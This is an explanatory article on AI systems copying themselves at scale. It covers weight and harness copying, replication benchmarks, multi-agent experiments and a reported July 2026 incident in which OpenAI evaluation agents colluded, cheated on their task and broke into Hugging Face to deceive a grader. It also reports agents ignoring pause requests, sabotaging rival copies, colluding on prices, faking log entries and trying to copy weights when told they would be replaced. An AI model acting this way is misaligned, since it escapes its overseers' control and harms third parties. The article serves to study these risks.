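# Copying of autonomous AI systems at scale, and why industrial-safety regulation does not fully cover it

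## What is copied when an AI system is copied, and who does the copying?

An AI system is software, and anyone who has its files and a suitable computer can start another instance of it. The new instance has the same abilities as the old one and needs no training. An operator, a thief, or a member of the public who downloaded the files may start it, and in recent experiments AI systems have also started copies of themselves. Some researchers and policymakers think this creates a distinct danger, because a very large number of AI systems acting without supervision could do serious harm even if each were less capable than a person. They add that industrial-safety regulation, which requires plant operators and manufacturers to assess and limit the dangers of their plants, machines and products, deals with things that do not multiply.

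### Weights, harness and agent

Today's leading AI systems are built on neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, a developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has that file and the right hardware can run the model.

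Running a model, which engineers call inference, means loading the weights into a processor's memory and computing an output from an input, without changing the weights. According to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts model files, a language model on its own answers one prompt and stops, with no memory between calls. To make it act, developers surround it with a harness, which is software that supplies instructions, tools and memory, carries out the actions the model's output calls for, feeds the results back in and runs the model again. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, similarly defines the harness as the system that enables a model to act as an agent. Some engineers reserve "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions, but "harness" in its broad sense covers everything except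 the model.

A model and its harness together make an agent, which can carry out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also defines agents as working with "little to no human oversight", and lists delegating tasks to other agents as an example of what they do. A copy is another running instance of the same AI system, whoever started it, and its host is the computer or group of computers it runs on. A weight file on a disk is not yet a copy in this sense, because it is not running.

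Many developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, states that nobody can recall such a model after its release and that users can remove its safeguards more easily. The Chinese company Alibaba released one open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, in April 2026. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-27B*, users can download the model and connect it to any of several harnesses, some of them from other developers.

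### What one more copy costs

The "27B" in that name stands for 27 billion parameters. Developers commonly store each parameter as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes:

27 billion × 2 bytes = 54 GB

A data-centre graphics processor such as Nvidia's A100 or H100 is available with 80 GB of memory, so the weights fit on one card. Developers can also round each number to 4 bits, or half a byte, usually at some loss of quality:

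27 billion × 0.5 bytes = 13.5 GB

Yvinec and Culliton (2025), in *Gemma 3 QAT Models*, report almost the same figures for a Google model of equal size: 54 GB uncompressed and 14.1 GB compressed. The compressed version runs on a desktop graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

A running model needs memory for both its weights and a record of the text it is working on, which grows with the text. According to the University of Virginia's *Gemma 3 Memory Requirements*, the Google model at 16 bits needs a total of 70.3 GB for about 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) but 108.8 GB for about 32,000, which is too much for one 80 GB card. This matters for agents because they accumulate long records as they work. Compression reduces the total for 32,000 tokens to 27.4 GB. The memory needed per token also varies with a model's design. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models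 Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, ran Qwen3.6-27B as a working agent on a single A100.

They put the rent of such a card at one to two dollars an hour. Making a leading model in the first place is another matter. The first stage of training alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. But the developer pays that once. Duplicating a file neither wears out the original nor degrades the duplicate, so the next copy costs only the transfer and the hardware to run it on. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, 54 GB takes a little more than seven minutes. At two dollars an hour, a hundred million dollars would keep about 5,700 copies of a one-card model going day and night for a year. (The comparison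 is a bit generous to the copier, since leading models are probably much larger than 27 billion parameters and each copy of one would need several cards.)

Nothing in an AI system's software limits how many copies can run, but hardware does. Ten thousand suitable graphics cards can hold ten thousand separately loaded copies of a one-card model, or five thousand of a model that needs two. An operator can run more agents on the same cards by loading the weights once and letting several agents share them, but those agents also share the card's speed. Anyone who wants still more copies has to buy, rent or steal more hardware. Air and colleagues note that only a small fraction of the servers reachable from the internet have suitable graphics processors. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, expects the computing demands of a current large model to make its covert spread easy to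 detect, though he allows that better hardware and algorithms may change this.

### Who starts the copies

Discussions of AI replication often slide between four situations that have little in common except that the number of copies goes up.

In the most ordinary case, an operator runs many copies on purpose. A company with ten thousand customer enquiries to answer, for example, starts as many instances as it needs and shuts them down in the evening. It knows where they are, pays for the hardware and can stop them all, so it is clearly in charge. The number of copies may still matter, because a fault in the model is present in every copy.

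Thousands of unconnected people copy an open-weight model. Each of them runs a copy for their own purpose and can switch it off. Nobody, including the developer, can switch off every copy, and the developer has no list of them.

A person may also launch an agent with the task of getting into other computers and setting up working copies of itself that do the same. An AI system that sets up a working copy of itself on another host is self-replicating. When its task is to spread, it resembles a computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine. Air and colleagues argue that criminal groups and state-aligned hackers have reasons to launch such agents. The person who launches one is to blame, but may have no more control over the later copies than a worm's creator has over the worm.

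A system may also copy itself unasked, for example during a long task that it would be more likely to complete if nobody could shut it down. People usually mean this when they speak of "rogue" AI, and it faces obstacles that the launched worm does not. A company's most capable model would first have to get its weights out of the company's servers, or recreate them, and then find the specialised hardware to run on. Air and colleagues regard these barriers as real but not fixed, since smaller models keep improving.

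Uncontrolled replication is self-replication that no person or organisation has authorised and that nobody can stop at a single point. A system that copies itself without being asked meets this definition once its copies are on hosts with different owners. A worm that someone launched can also meet it, if the worm makes copies that the launcher did not order and cannot recall. An operator's fleet does not meet it, however large the fleet is. Downloads of an open-weight model do not meet it either, because people make those copies one at a time, although such a model is an obvious choice for building a worm.

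### Copying only the prompt and the harness

A system can also spread without moving any weights. Around the end of January 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines or rented servers, became very popular. A few text files determine how each OpenClaw agent behaves. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, one of them holds the agent's personality, values and communication style, and the agent reads it at the start of every session. The model itself usually runs on a company's servers, and OpenClaw reaches it over the internet.

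In March the essay *Personality Self-Replicators* concluded that such an agent has to move only its own text files, about 50 KB, to reproduce, because anyone can download the rest of OpenClaw. The essay puts the weights of a large hosted model at about 1 TB (500 billion parameters at two bytes each), twenty million times as much. In its deliberately harmless example, Alice creates an agent called BobClaw and tells it to copy itself to DigitalOcean, a company that rents out servers. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her account to create a virtual server, downloads OpenClaw onto it, copies its text files across and starts the new instance. The worrying version is the same sequence with nobody paying attention, on servers that the agent pays for itself through gig work, cryptocurrency or fraud.

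Replicators of this kind are easy to copy, but they are also comparatively easy to shut down, because each one depends on a hosting company, a model provider and a payment service, any of which could cut it off if they noticed it. The essay therefore compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses and does not predict an existential threat. It credits the idea to RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK government's AI Security Institute published in 2025.

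This is less reassuring if the agent can move to another provider, or to an open-weight model on hardware that no provider supervises. When the essay appeared, open-weight models were not yet good enough at long tasks to make this attractive, but they are improving. It is also unclear how much of an agent survives the move. In *persona self replication experiment*, published in April 2026, a persona running on a specially trained version of OpenAI's GPT-4o directed its own transfer to the ordinary GPT-4o and then to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. The experimenters report that the transfer worked, but part of their evidence is that the original had difficulty telling the offspring from itself, which seems a rather weak test.

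### Capability, propensity and self-improvement

Air and colleagues distinguish a system's capability to copy itself from its propensity to do so without being told to. Their experiment measured capability, because the prompt instructed the agent to break into a server and replicate there. A system needs neither when an operator or downloader copies it. A worm launched by a person needs only the capability, because the person supplies the aim, while a system that copies itself unasked needs both.

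So when a model copies itself in a laboratory because it was told to, that is direct evidence about worms but at most half of the evidence needed about rogue systems, since it doesn't show whether they would try without instruction. Air and colleagues cite a December 2025 report in which the UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, though some models have tried to copy their weights when experimenters told them they would be replaced. The evidence on capability is also open to dispute. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, rates the evidence for autonomous replication as speculative and conflicting, but it considers only two studies on this point, both from 2025.

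Copying is also different from self-improvement, because an exact duplicate of a weight file has the same abilities as the original. Hintze concludes that a model that spreads by copying its file does not evolve, because evolution needs variation that offspring inherit. A model could introduce variation by training its successor instead. Hintze got this to work with tiny models of at most about 1.2 million parameters, each of which produced a short program that trained the next model to produce the same program. Most copying errors broke the program, but one fell in a comment, where it did no harm, and passed to the next two generations. These models could do nothing except reproduce, and Hintze judges that reproducing this way is technically and economically infeasible for large language models for now.

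Prompt-and-harness replicators are something of an exception, because an agent can rewrite its own text files and the next copy inherits the changes. Files that happen to help an agent spread would become more common over time. The underlying model still limits what these agents can do.

### The argument in four premises

The argument about mass copying concludes that a large population of AI systems could do serious harm and that rules for factories, machines and products would not contain it. It needs four premises:

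1. Copies are cheap. Once a trained model exists, another running instance costs a file transfer and some hardware, and nothing in the software limits the number.
2. Numbers add power. Many copies together can do damage that one could not, even if each is less capable than a person.
3. Copies can persist without an operator. They can go on running, and perhaps multiplying, when no identifiable person or organisation directs them or is able to stop them all. This is false of a company's own fleet, which is why ten thousand copies in one data centre and ten thousand on strangers' machines are different problems.
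4. Existing rules presuppose the opposite. Industrial-safety regulation looks for an identified operator or maker who can control the dangerous thing, whereas an agent's copy made outside any registration scheme "stands outside every legal loop", in the words of *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents.

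## Why would many copies matter if each is less capable than a person?

Cheap copies are dangerous only if many of them can do harm that one could not. More copies don't always achieve more, since a thousand copies of a chess program that loses to beginners would still lose to beginners. The best-known argument that numbers can matter is *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, on his blog Cold Takes. Karnofsky argued that AI systems of roughly human ability would be enough to defeat humanity because there could be so many of them. Other writers had focused on "superintelligence", meaning a system far more capable than any person.

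### Hundreds of millions of copies

Karnofsky started from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computation it would take to train and to run an AI system that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. He assumed 10^30 arithmetic operations for training and 10^14 operations per second for running one copy:

10^30 operations ÷ 10^14 operations per second = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

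Whoever trained the system could use the computing power from training to run several hundred million copies for about a year. Karnofsky writes that the copies would outnumber the US armed forces by more than a hundred to one and equal 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. He treats this number as a starting point, since the copies could earn money and rent hardware to run more copies.

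The estimate assumes that a single AI system with human-level skills arrives around 2036 and costs far more to train than to run. Karnofsky also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the copies coordinate against people, and he leaves the question of why they would to other essays.

Some of this has changed since 2022. Developers have produced successive systems that are better than most people at some things and worse at others, rather than one system that arrives at human level. They also get better results by letting a model work for longer on each task, which makes each working copy more expensive to run. The hardware of 2026 is also far short of what Karnofsky envisaged for 2036. An Nvidia H100 card performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at its peak, so by his figures each card could run ten human-level copies. But a 500-billion-parameter model has 1 TB of weights, which take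 up thirteen 80 GB cards. A cluster of 100,000 such cards, about the size developers use for training, would hold about 7,700 separately loaded copies. If fifty agents shared each set of weights, the cluster could run about 385,000 agents, though each would run more slowly. That is more than the number of people Google employs, but about a thousandth of Karnofsky's figure.

He expected people to start the copies themselves because doing so is useful to them, and that expectation has held up well. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for one set of experiments.

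The important assumption here, though, is that each copy has human-level skill. A footnote in the essay allows for more copies of a smaller model, as long as their total productivity is at least as high. But the productivity of less capable copies doesn't simply add up, and how much a thousand of them can do depends on the task. Karnofsky also considers the objection that people could unplug the servers. He answers that a large population of AI systems would probably secure some hardware, for example through human allies who rent it. This also requires the copies to be capable enough, which their number alone doesn't establish.

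### Trying the same thing many times

The simplest advantage of numbers is that many copies can attempt the same task. If an agent has a 1% chance of success, it fails with probability 0.99, and 500 independent attempts all fail with probability 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. At least one of them succeeds 99.3% of the time. In general, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts, each with probability p, is

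1 − (1 − p)^k

Enough copies of an agent that nearly always fails can together succeed reliably, provided that failures use few resources and don't alert anyone.

This calculation assumes that the agent has the same 1% chance on every task. Suppose instead that it has no chance on 90% of the tasks and a 10% chance on each of the others. Its average is still 1%, but 500 attempts at each task solve only about 10% of the tasks. Nearly all of those are solved within the first 44 attempts, so the rest add almost nothing. The table shows the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once under different assumptions, all with the same average.

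| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 50 attempts | 500 attempts | 5,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every task | 1% | 39.5% | 99.3% | about 100% |
| Spread evenly between 0 and 2% | 1% | 36.9% | 90.0% | 99.0% |
| 10% on a tenth of the tasks, zero on the rest | 1% | 9.9% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

A test that reports only the average cannot tell these agents apart.

Real models' chances of success seem to vary widely from problem to problem. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) used data from language models that had attempted each of 128 mathematics problems many times. They measured the shortfall from certain success as the negative logarithm of the success rate, which is close to the failure rate once success is likely. On any single problem, this shortfall shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, k, as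 the formula predicts. Averaged over all the problems, it shrank much more slowly, as a power law, k^−b. If b = 0.5, halving the remaining failures takes four times as many attempts.

Schaeffer and colleagues traced the difference to a small number of problems on which the model has a tiny chance of success per attempt. These stay unsolved long after the others are solved, and they dominate the average. The average follows k^−b for large k if the density of problems with success chance p behaves like p^(b−1) near zero, and under mild conditions only if it does. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same slow decline for the failure rate itself. So extra copies keep helping as long as some tasks have a small but real chance of success, but they don't help with tasks the model cannot solve.

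ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent must exploit a software flaw, gives an idea of how large a share of tasks can remain unsolved however many copies try. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, had never been solved by any of the company's models before July 2026. Some of these were impossible to solve in the intended way, so another ten thousand copies would presumably have failed at them too unless they cheated.

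Someone or something also has to identify which attempt succeeded. This is easy when a program either unlocks a file or doesn't, but harder with legal advice. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put the same questions to 15 models, and for 98.4% of them, at least one model answered correctly. Without an answer key, the natural way to choose an answer is by majority vote, which was right only 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model at 90.5%. Making many attempts therefore helps most on tasks with a clear signal of success, such as breaking into a computer.

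### Dividing the work

Copies can also work on different parts of a job, as people in a company do. Whether this helps depends heavily on the job. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations. The study used models from three developers on six sets of tasks, including web browsing, financial analysis and software engineering, and kept the tools, instructions and total computation the same.

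Teams of agents did best on financial analysis, where a team with one agent coordinating the others improved on a single agent's performance by 80.8%. On a planning task in which each step depended on the steps before it, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could do more than about 45% of the work correctly, because there was less left to gain and the agents still had to coordinate. When agents worked separately and nobody checked their output, errors in their working multiplied 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times with a central coordinator.

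Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to a "coordination tax". A single agent can see the whole history of its work, while the members of a team have to condense what they know into messages, which loses information. Their statistical model accounts for only a little over a third of the variation in performance, so these are tendencies rather than laws. The results also may not apply directly to mass copying, because the experiments tested the effect of splitting a fixed amount of computation among several agents, whereas someone who adds copies on stolen or rented hardware increases the total.

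Adding agents doesn't guarantee progress either. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a paper on teams of agents in software development, cites several studies in which the gains level off or turn negative as the number grows. Researchers have blamed duplicated work, a lack of variety among the agents and the cost of coordinating them. (The title refers to a classic book on software projects, known for its warning that adding programmers to a late project makes it later.)

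*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes an experiment in which 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Agents running the Mythos Preview model found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens. Separate agents that could not communicate, each assigned its own section of code, found 21 in 6.5 million tokens. About half of the group's finds lay outside the areas assigned to the separate agents, and within those areas the two methods were about equally efficient per token. However, the two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, and the agents in the group specialised and built tools for themselves. Cooperation changed which flaws the agents found more clearly than it changed how many they found per token.

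Searching for flaws is easy to divide, since an agent that misses one doesn't spoil the others' work. Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a computer game together, and all of the games were bad. The share of proposed changes that made it into the finished program fell as groups grew, steeply for two older models. With 80 agents, those models proposed 876 and 980 changes but completed few of them, because the proposals conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Two newer models avoided the problem mainly by having each agent keep to its own files. Only the newest model, Sonnet 5, had agents share files and still got most of its changes accepted.

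Groups can fail to use knowledge their members already have. In another of Anthropic's experiments, four agents had to choose between two options, and each had some facts the others lacked. The facts they shared pointed to the wrong choice. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The groups were right about 85% of the time with Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, and 17 to 36% of the time with the other models.

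These results make it hard to defend a general rule about whether a thousand weak agents equal one strong one. Extra agents help most when the work splits into separate pieces and it is easy to check whether each piece is done. Improvement between model generations also suggests that some limits on teamwork are temporary.

### Failing on the same day

Many copies can do damage without cooperating or even trying to cause harm. Suppose an operator runs 100,000 copies, each of which fails on average once in 100,000 days. If the failures are independent, about one copy fails per day. Some days have no failures and some have two or three, but a day with ten or more would happen only about once in 25,000 years. A small repair team can handle this.

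Now suppose that the copies share a trigger, such as a message that they all receive and mishandle. Each copy still fails once in 100,000 days, and the long-run average is still one failure per day. But the operator sees no failures for 274 years on average, and then all 100,000 copies fail on the same day. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Testing one copy, however carefully, gives the same failure rate in both cases.

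Shared faults also weaken backups. If two monitors each miss one problem in a thousand and their errors are independent, both will miss the same problem only one time in a million. If they miss the same problems, the combined miss rate is still one in a thousand.

Copies of one model fall between these extremes. They have the same weights, but they work on different tasks, read different texts, and usually choose their words with some randomness. Even so, they can be very alike. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 30 agents started work at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. Agents free to write any short story repeatedly chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Matching names and titles are harmless, but copies that make the same arbitrary choice will often make the same mistake. Anthropic expects more variety in ordinary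 use, where agents have different histories and come from different developers.

Buying models from different developers may provide less independence than one would hope, because the models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers to the same test questions and found substantial agreement even where both models in a pair were wrong. In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often. In the study of Colombian law, the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Multiple-choice tests exaggerate this agreement a little, since there are only a few wrong options and models sometimes choose the same one by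 chance. They also measure knowledge rather than behaviour.

Ordinary software has already had a large common-cause failure. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. The update made CrowdStrike's program try to read a 21st input value when there were only 20, which crashed the computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines by Microsoft's estimate, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. Many machines could not start up to receive a corrected file, so technicians had to repair them one by one. The software caused this disruption without any intelligence, because the same program was running in many important places at once. CrowdStrike also knew what it had sent out, and every machine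 had an owner who wanted it repaired. Nobody would have these advantages with stray copies of an AI system.

An AI agent can also fail by doing something harmful rather than by stopping. William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on groups of AI systems, thinks developers underestimate this risk. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, he explains that agents can turn harmful together without a hidden long-term plan. Many agents at one company read the same code repository, and something in it could lead all of them to misbehave at once, or one agent could pass a bad idea on to the others. He recommends never using a model to monitor copies of itself, and ideally using a monitor from a different model family. The research on correlated errors suggests that this would help, but perhaps less than expected.

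### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents cooperated on an attack on the model-hosting company Hugging Face, although no one had told them to. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone, to measure its models' hacking ability using ExploitGym. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which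 OpenAI sells to the public.

OpenAI had started these copies itself, on computers it controlled, so the incident was neither self-replication nor uncontrolled replication. It is evidence about what copies can do once they are running.

On 8 July an agent with an impossible task noticed that it could leave messages in an internal store of software packages that other agents also used, and it asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined in. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% came from the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they had read a published description of ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic grader would also check how they had found the answers. So they looked for a way to deceive it, and on 10 July some of them turned to Hugging Face, hoping to find information about the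 grader. They used leaked login details and previously unknown software flaws to get into the company's servers, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

The agents divided up the work as they went along. One agent coordinated, sending hundreds of assignments that others passed on. Some took steps that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results would help the rest. One such experiment was meant to find out what the grader does after an agent submits its answer, which no agent can see on its own because it stops running at that point. Several agents left behind small programs that would report to the others, and one of these revealed part of the command that started the grader. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even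 with much more time. Their judgement is informed but untested, since nobody has repeated the attack with one agent for comparison.

Anthropic found that cooperating agents and separate agents discovered security flaws at a similar cost. Anderson points out that a flaw usually sits in one place, where a single agent can find it. Many cooperating copies can still help in an attack on a company, which has to link several discoveries together and goes better if the attackers can take many actions before the defenders respond.

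But coordination was often poor. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and went ahead when nobody answered. Another tried an experiment at its peers' urging and never came back. Agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. The whole effort was also unnecessary. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had. Hundreds of copies had accepted the same false belief, and talking to each other had not corrected it.

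More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack soon joined the attack. This figure doesn't show how often copies of the model would join in general, because most of the agents that OpenAI launched never reached the board, and those that did had usually found it while looking for ways to cheat. Some agents refused to take part and wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical.

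The conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses in its public products. When it later tested agents with the ordinary ChatGPT instructions and harness, they were in some cases over 100 times less likely to compromise the infrastructure. OpenAI also reports that its monitoring system, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. These findings are reassuring about OpenAI's products, but less so about stolen or downloaded copies, because the new operator decides which safeguards to keep.

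The investigators acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. They had about 1,300 very long records of agents' work, too much to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. This was one of the two models involved in the attack, and they warn that its summaries may have made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were. About 7% of the records contained entries that the agents had faked, though all the fakes they found were small tests.

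People disagree about whether to call this a "rogue" AI incident, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) did. OpenAI had denied that the models had any malicious intent. Fortune (2026) reported in July that, according to the company, they had acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, likewise said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". By late August OpenAI was calling the incident a "warning shot" and describing dangerous actions "that no human directed". One of the independent investigators added in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it might be the last such warning.

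Both descriptions fit the facts. The agents were trying to pass OpenAI's test, and there is no sign that they wanted to escape or survive for their own sake. But they broke the test's rules and attacked another company, and some of them noted in their reasoning that they probably had no permission. "Rogue" is a fair word if it means acting without authority, but misleading if it suggests that the agents had aims of their own or were beyond OpenAI's reach. OpenAI could stop them once it knew what was happening, but it did not notice until 19 July, 11 days after the first request for help.

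### When copies work against each other

An experiment in Anthropic's August study suggests that copies of one model do not naturally take each other's side, despite what the incident might imply. The company gave three copies of the same model access to one server and asked each to rewrite the program on it in a different programming language. At first, no copy had information about the others. Only one could succeed, and they had four hours.

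Copies of every model Anthropic tested soon assumed that somebody was deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage each other. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised their own programs as a rival's. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. With two older models, most runs either ended with one copy locking the others out or did not end at all. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, often after one copy had won by force. In some runs, the Mythos 5 copies agreed to a speed contest between the languages, and the losers gave up the task their user had set them.

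The tasks probably explain the difference between this and the Hugging Face incident. Copies share weights, and therefore abilities and habits, but each agent gets its immediate goal mainly from its instructions. The ExploitGym agents had different tasks but faced the same obstacle, and one could succeed without hindering another, whereas Anthropic's three copies could succeed only by hindering each other. Training also affects whether agents cooperate. OpenAI believes that its agents' unauthorised cooperation grew out of training that taught them to work with other agents, so a model trained differently might not behave the same way.

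Copies that different people start for different purposes would often have conflicting goals, at least at first, which weakens Karnofsky's scenario of hundreds of millions of copies acting together against people. The scenario could still happen, because agents can discover a common interest. In an Anthropic experiment, three to eight agents played competing sellers, each told to maximise its own profit. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they could talk privately, and even without private talks they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

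Conflict between copies does not protect anyone else either. In real life, the program that the three copies were fighting over would have been a working service, and every round of sabotage would have hurt its users. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. Each tried to get its own jobs through by repeating its requests, up to 30 times per second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

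## Can present systems copy themselves without help?

People started every copy in the incidents and experiments described so far. For a population to grow without human help, AI systems must be able to set up new copies themselves. Researchers have tested this since at least 2023, and the results depend heavily on how much of the work the researchers did beforehand.

### Copying to an open machine

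In an early test in 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai gave an agent access to a computer's command line and told it to replicate itself. According to Živě.cz's *AI se umí zduplikovat!*, a Czech news report from January 2025, the agent had to identify its own files, copy them and start a second instance on the same computer or one connected to it. An agent built on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in half of its trials, and one built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in 90%. At one point an agent concluded that the computer was malfunctioning and restarted it, which also shut down the agent.

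The Fudan group then extended the test to 32 models, nearly all open-weight, in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). Each model was put into the same harness and given ten trials. A trial counted as a success only if the copy ran separately from the original, answered requests and could do everything the original could. Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded. Larger models did better, with success rates rising from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion. With only ten trials per model, seven successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 90%, but the general trend with size is believable.

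OpenAI and Google DeepMind had recently tested their own models on parts of the same job and reported that the models could do few of them. The models that succeeded at Fudan ranked well below those companies' models on public leaderboards. Pan and colleagues complain that neither company published enough about its harness for others to repeat the tests. Their own harness made the model list what it still lacked and plan three steps ahead, which may have helped. If so, a low score can reflect a poor harness as much as a weak model.

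But the Fudan agents copied themselves to a machine they already had access to, which is ordinary system administration. Computer viruses, which have no intelligence, have copied themselves without permission for decades. O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, made this point about a later and harder experiment. A virus is also far smaller than a file of weights.

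Copying alone is nothing new, as the objection says. But a virus follows a routine that its author wrote for a known kind of machine, while the Fudan agents had to devise their own. In further tests, Pan and colleagues gave them target machines with missing software, a restricted network or too little disk space, and some agents still got a copy running. The Fudan work is therefore better evidence that the agents can adapt than that they can spread.

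### Testing the parts separately

RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests the steps of self-copying separately instead of asking a model to make a whole copy. Its 86 tasks form 20 families in four groups: obtaining money and computing power, getting weights out of their owner's systems, setting up copies on new computers, and keeping those copies running. Of the five leading models in the study, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. It scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 when AISI used only the hardest versions of the tasks.

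These scores count a task as solved if any of ten tries succeeds. If the tries are independent and equally likely to succeed, a model with a 6.7% chance per try has a 50% chance of solving the task by this measure. The measure suits an agent that can fail repeatedly without consequences, but it overstates how well an agent would do if its first mistake would lose it its account or alert somebody.

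Models could rent servers, write programs that spread by themselves and get model weights past simple security. They struggled to pass the identity checks that some companies require of new customers and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. AISI concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat but were improving rapidly. In a later AISI report, cited by Air and colleagues, success on AISI's replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

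Success on separate tasks is weak evidence that a system can do the whole job, because every stage has to work. If four independent stages each had a 60% chance of success, all four would succeed only 13% of the time. *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent found a weakness in about 80% of cases and exploited it in about 53% of those. When the exploit worked, the agent copied itself 88% of the time, using some ready-made helper tools. The full attack worked about 37% of the time.

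### Breaking in first

In May 2026 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, published the experiment by Air and colleagues cited earlier, which tested both the break-in and the copying. In the main test, one machine hosted the agent and a second hosted a deliberately vulnerable website. A single prompt told the agent to break into the second machine and install a complete working copy of a model and its harness there. No person intervened after that prompt.

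The researchers tracked eight milestones. To break in, the agent had to find the website, obtain login details, log in and gain full control of the machine. To replicate, it had to find the model's files, get the weights onto the new machine, start the model and have it answer a request. Only a run that reached the eighth milestone counted as a success. The published percentages leave out runs in which the model refused the task, so the table gives percentages with and without those runs.

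| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success, refusals excluded | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
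| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

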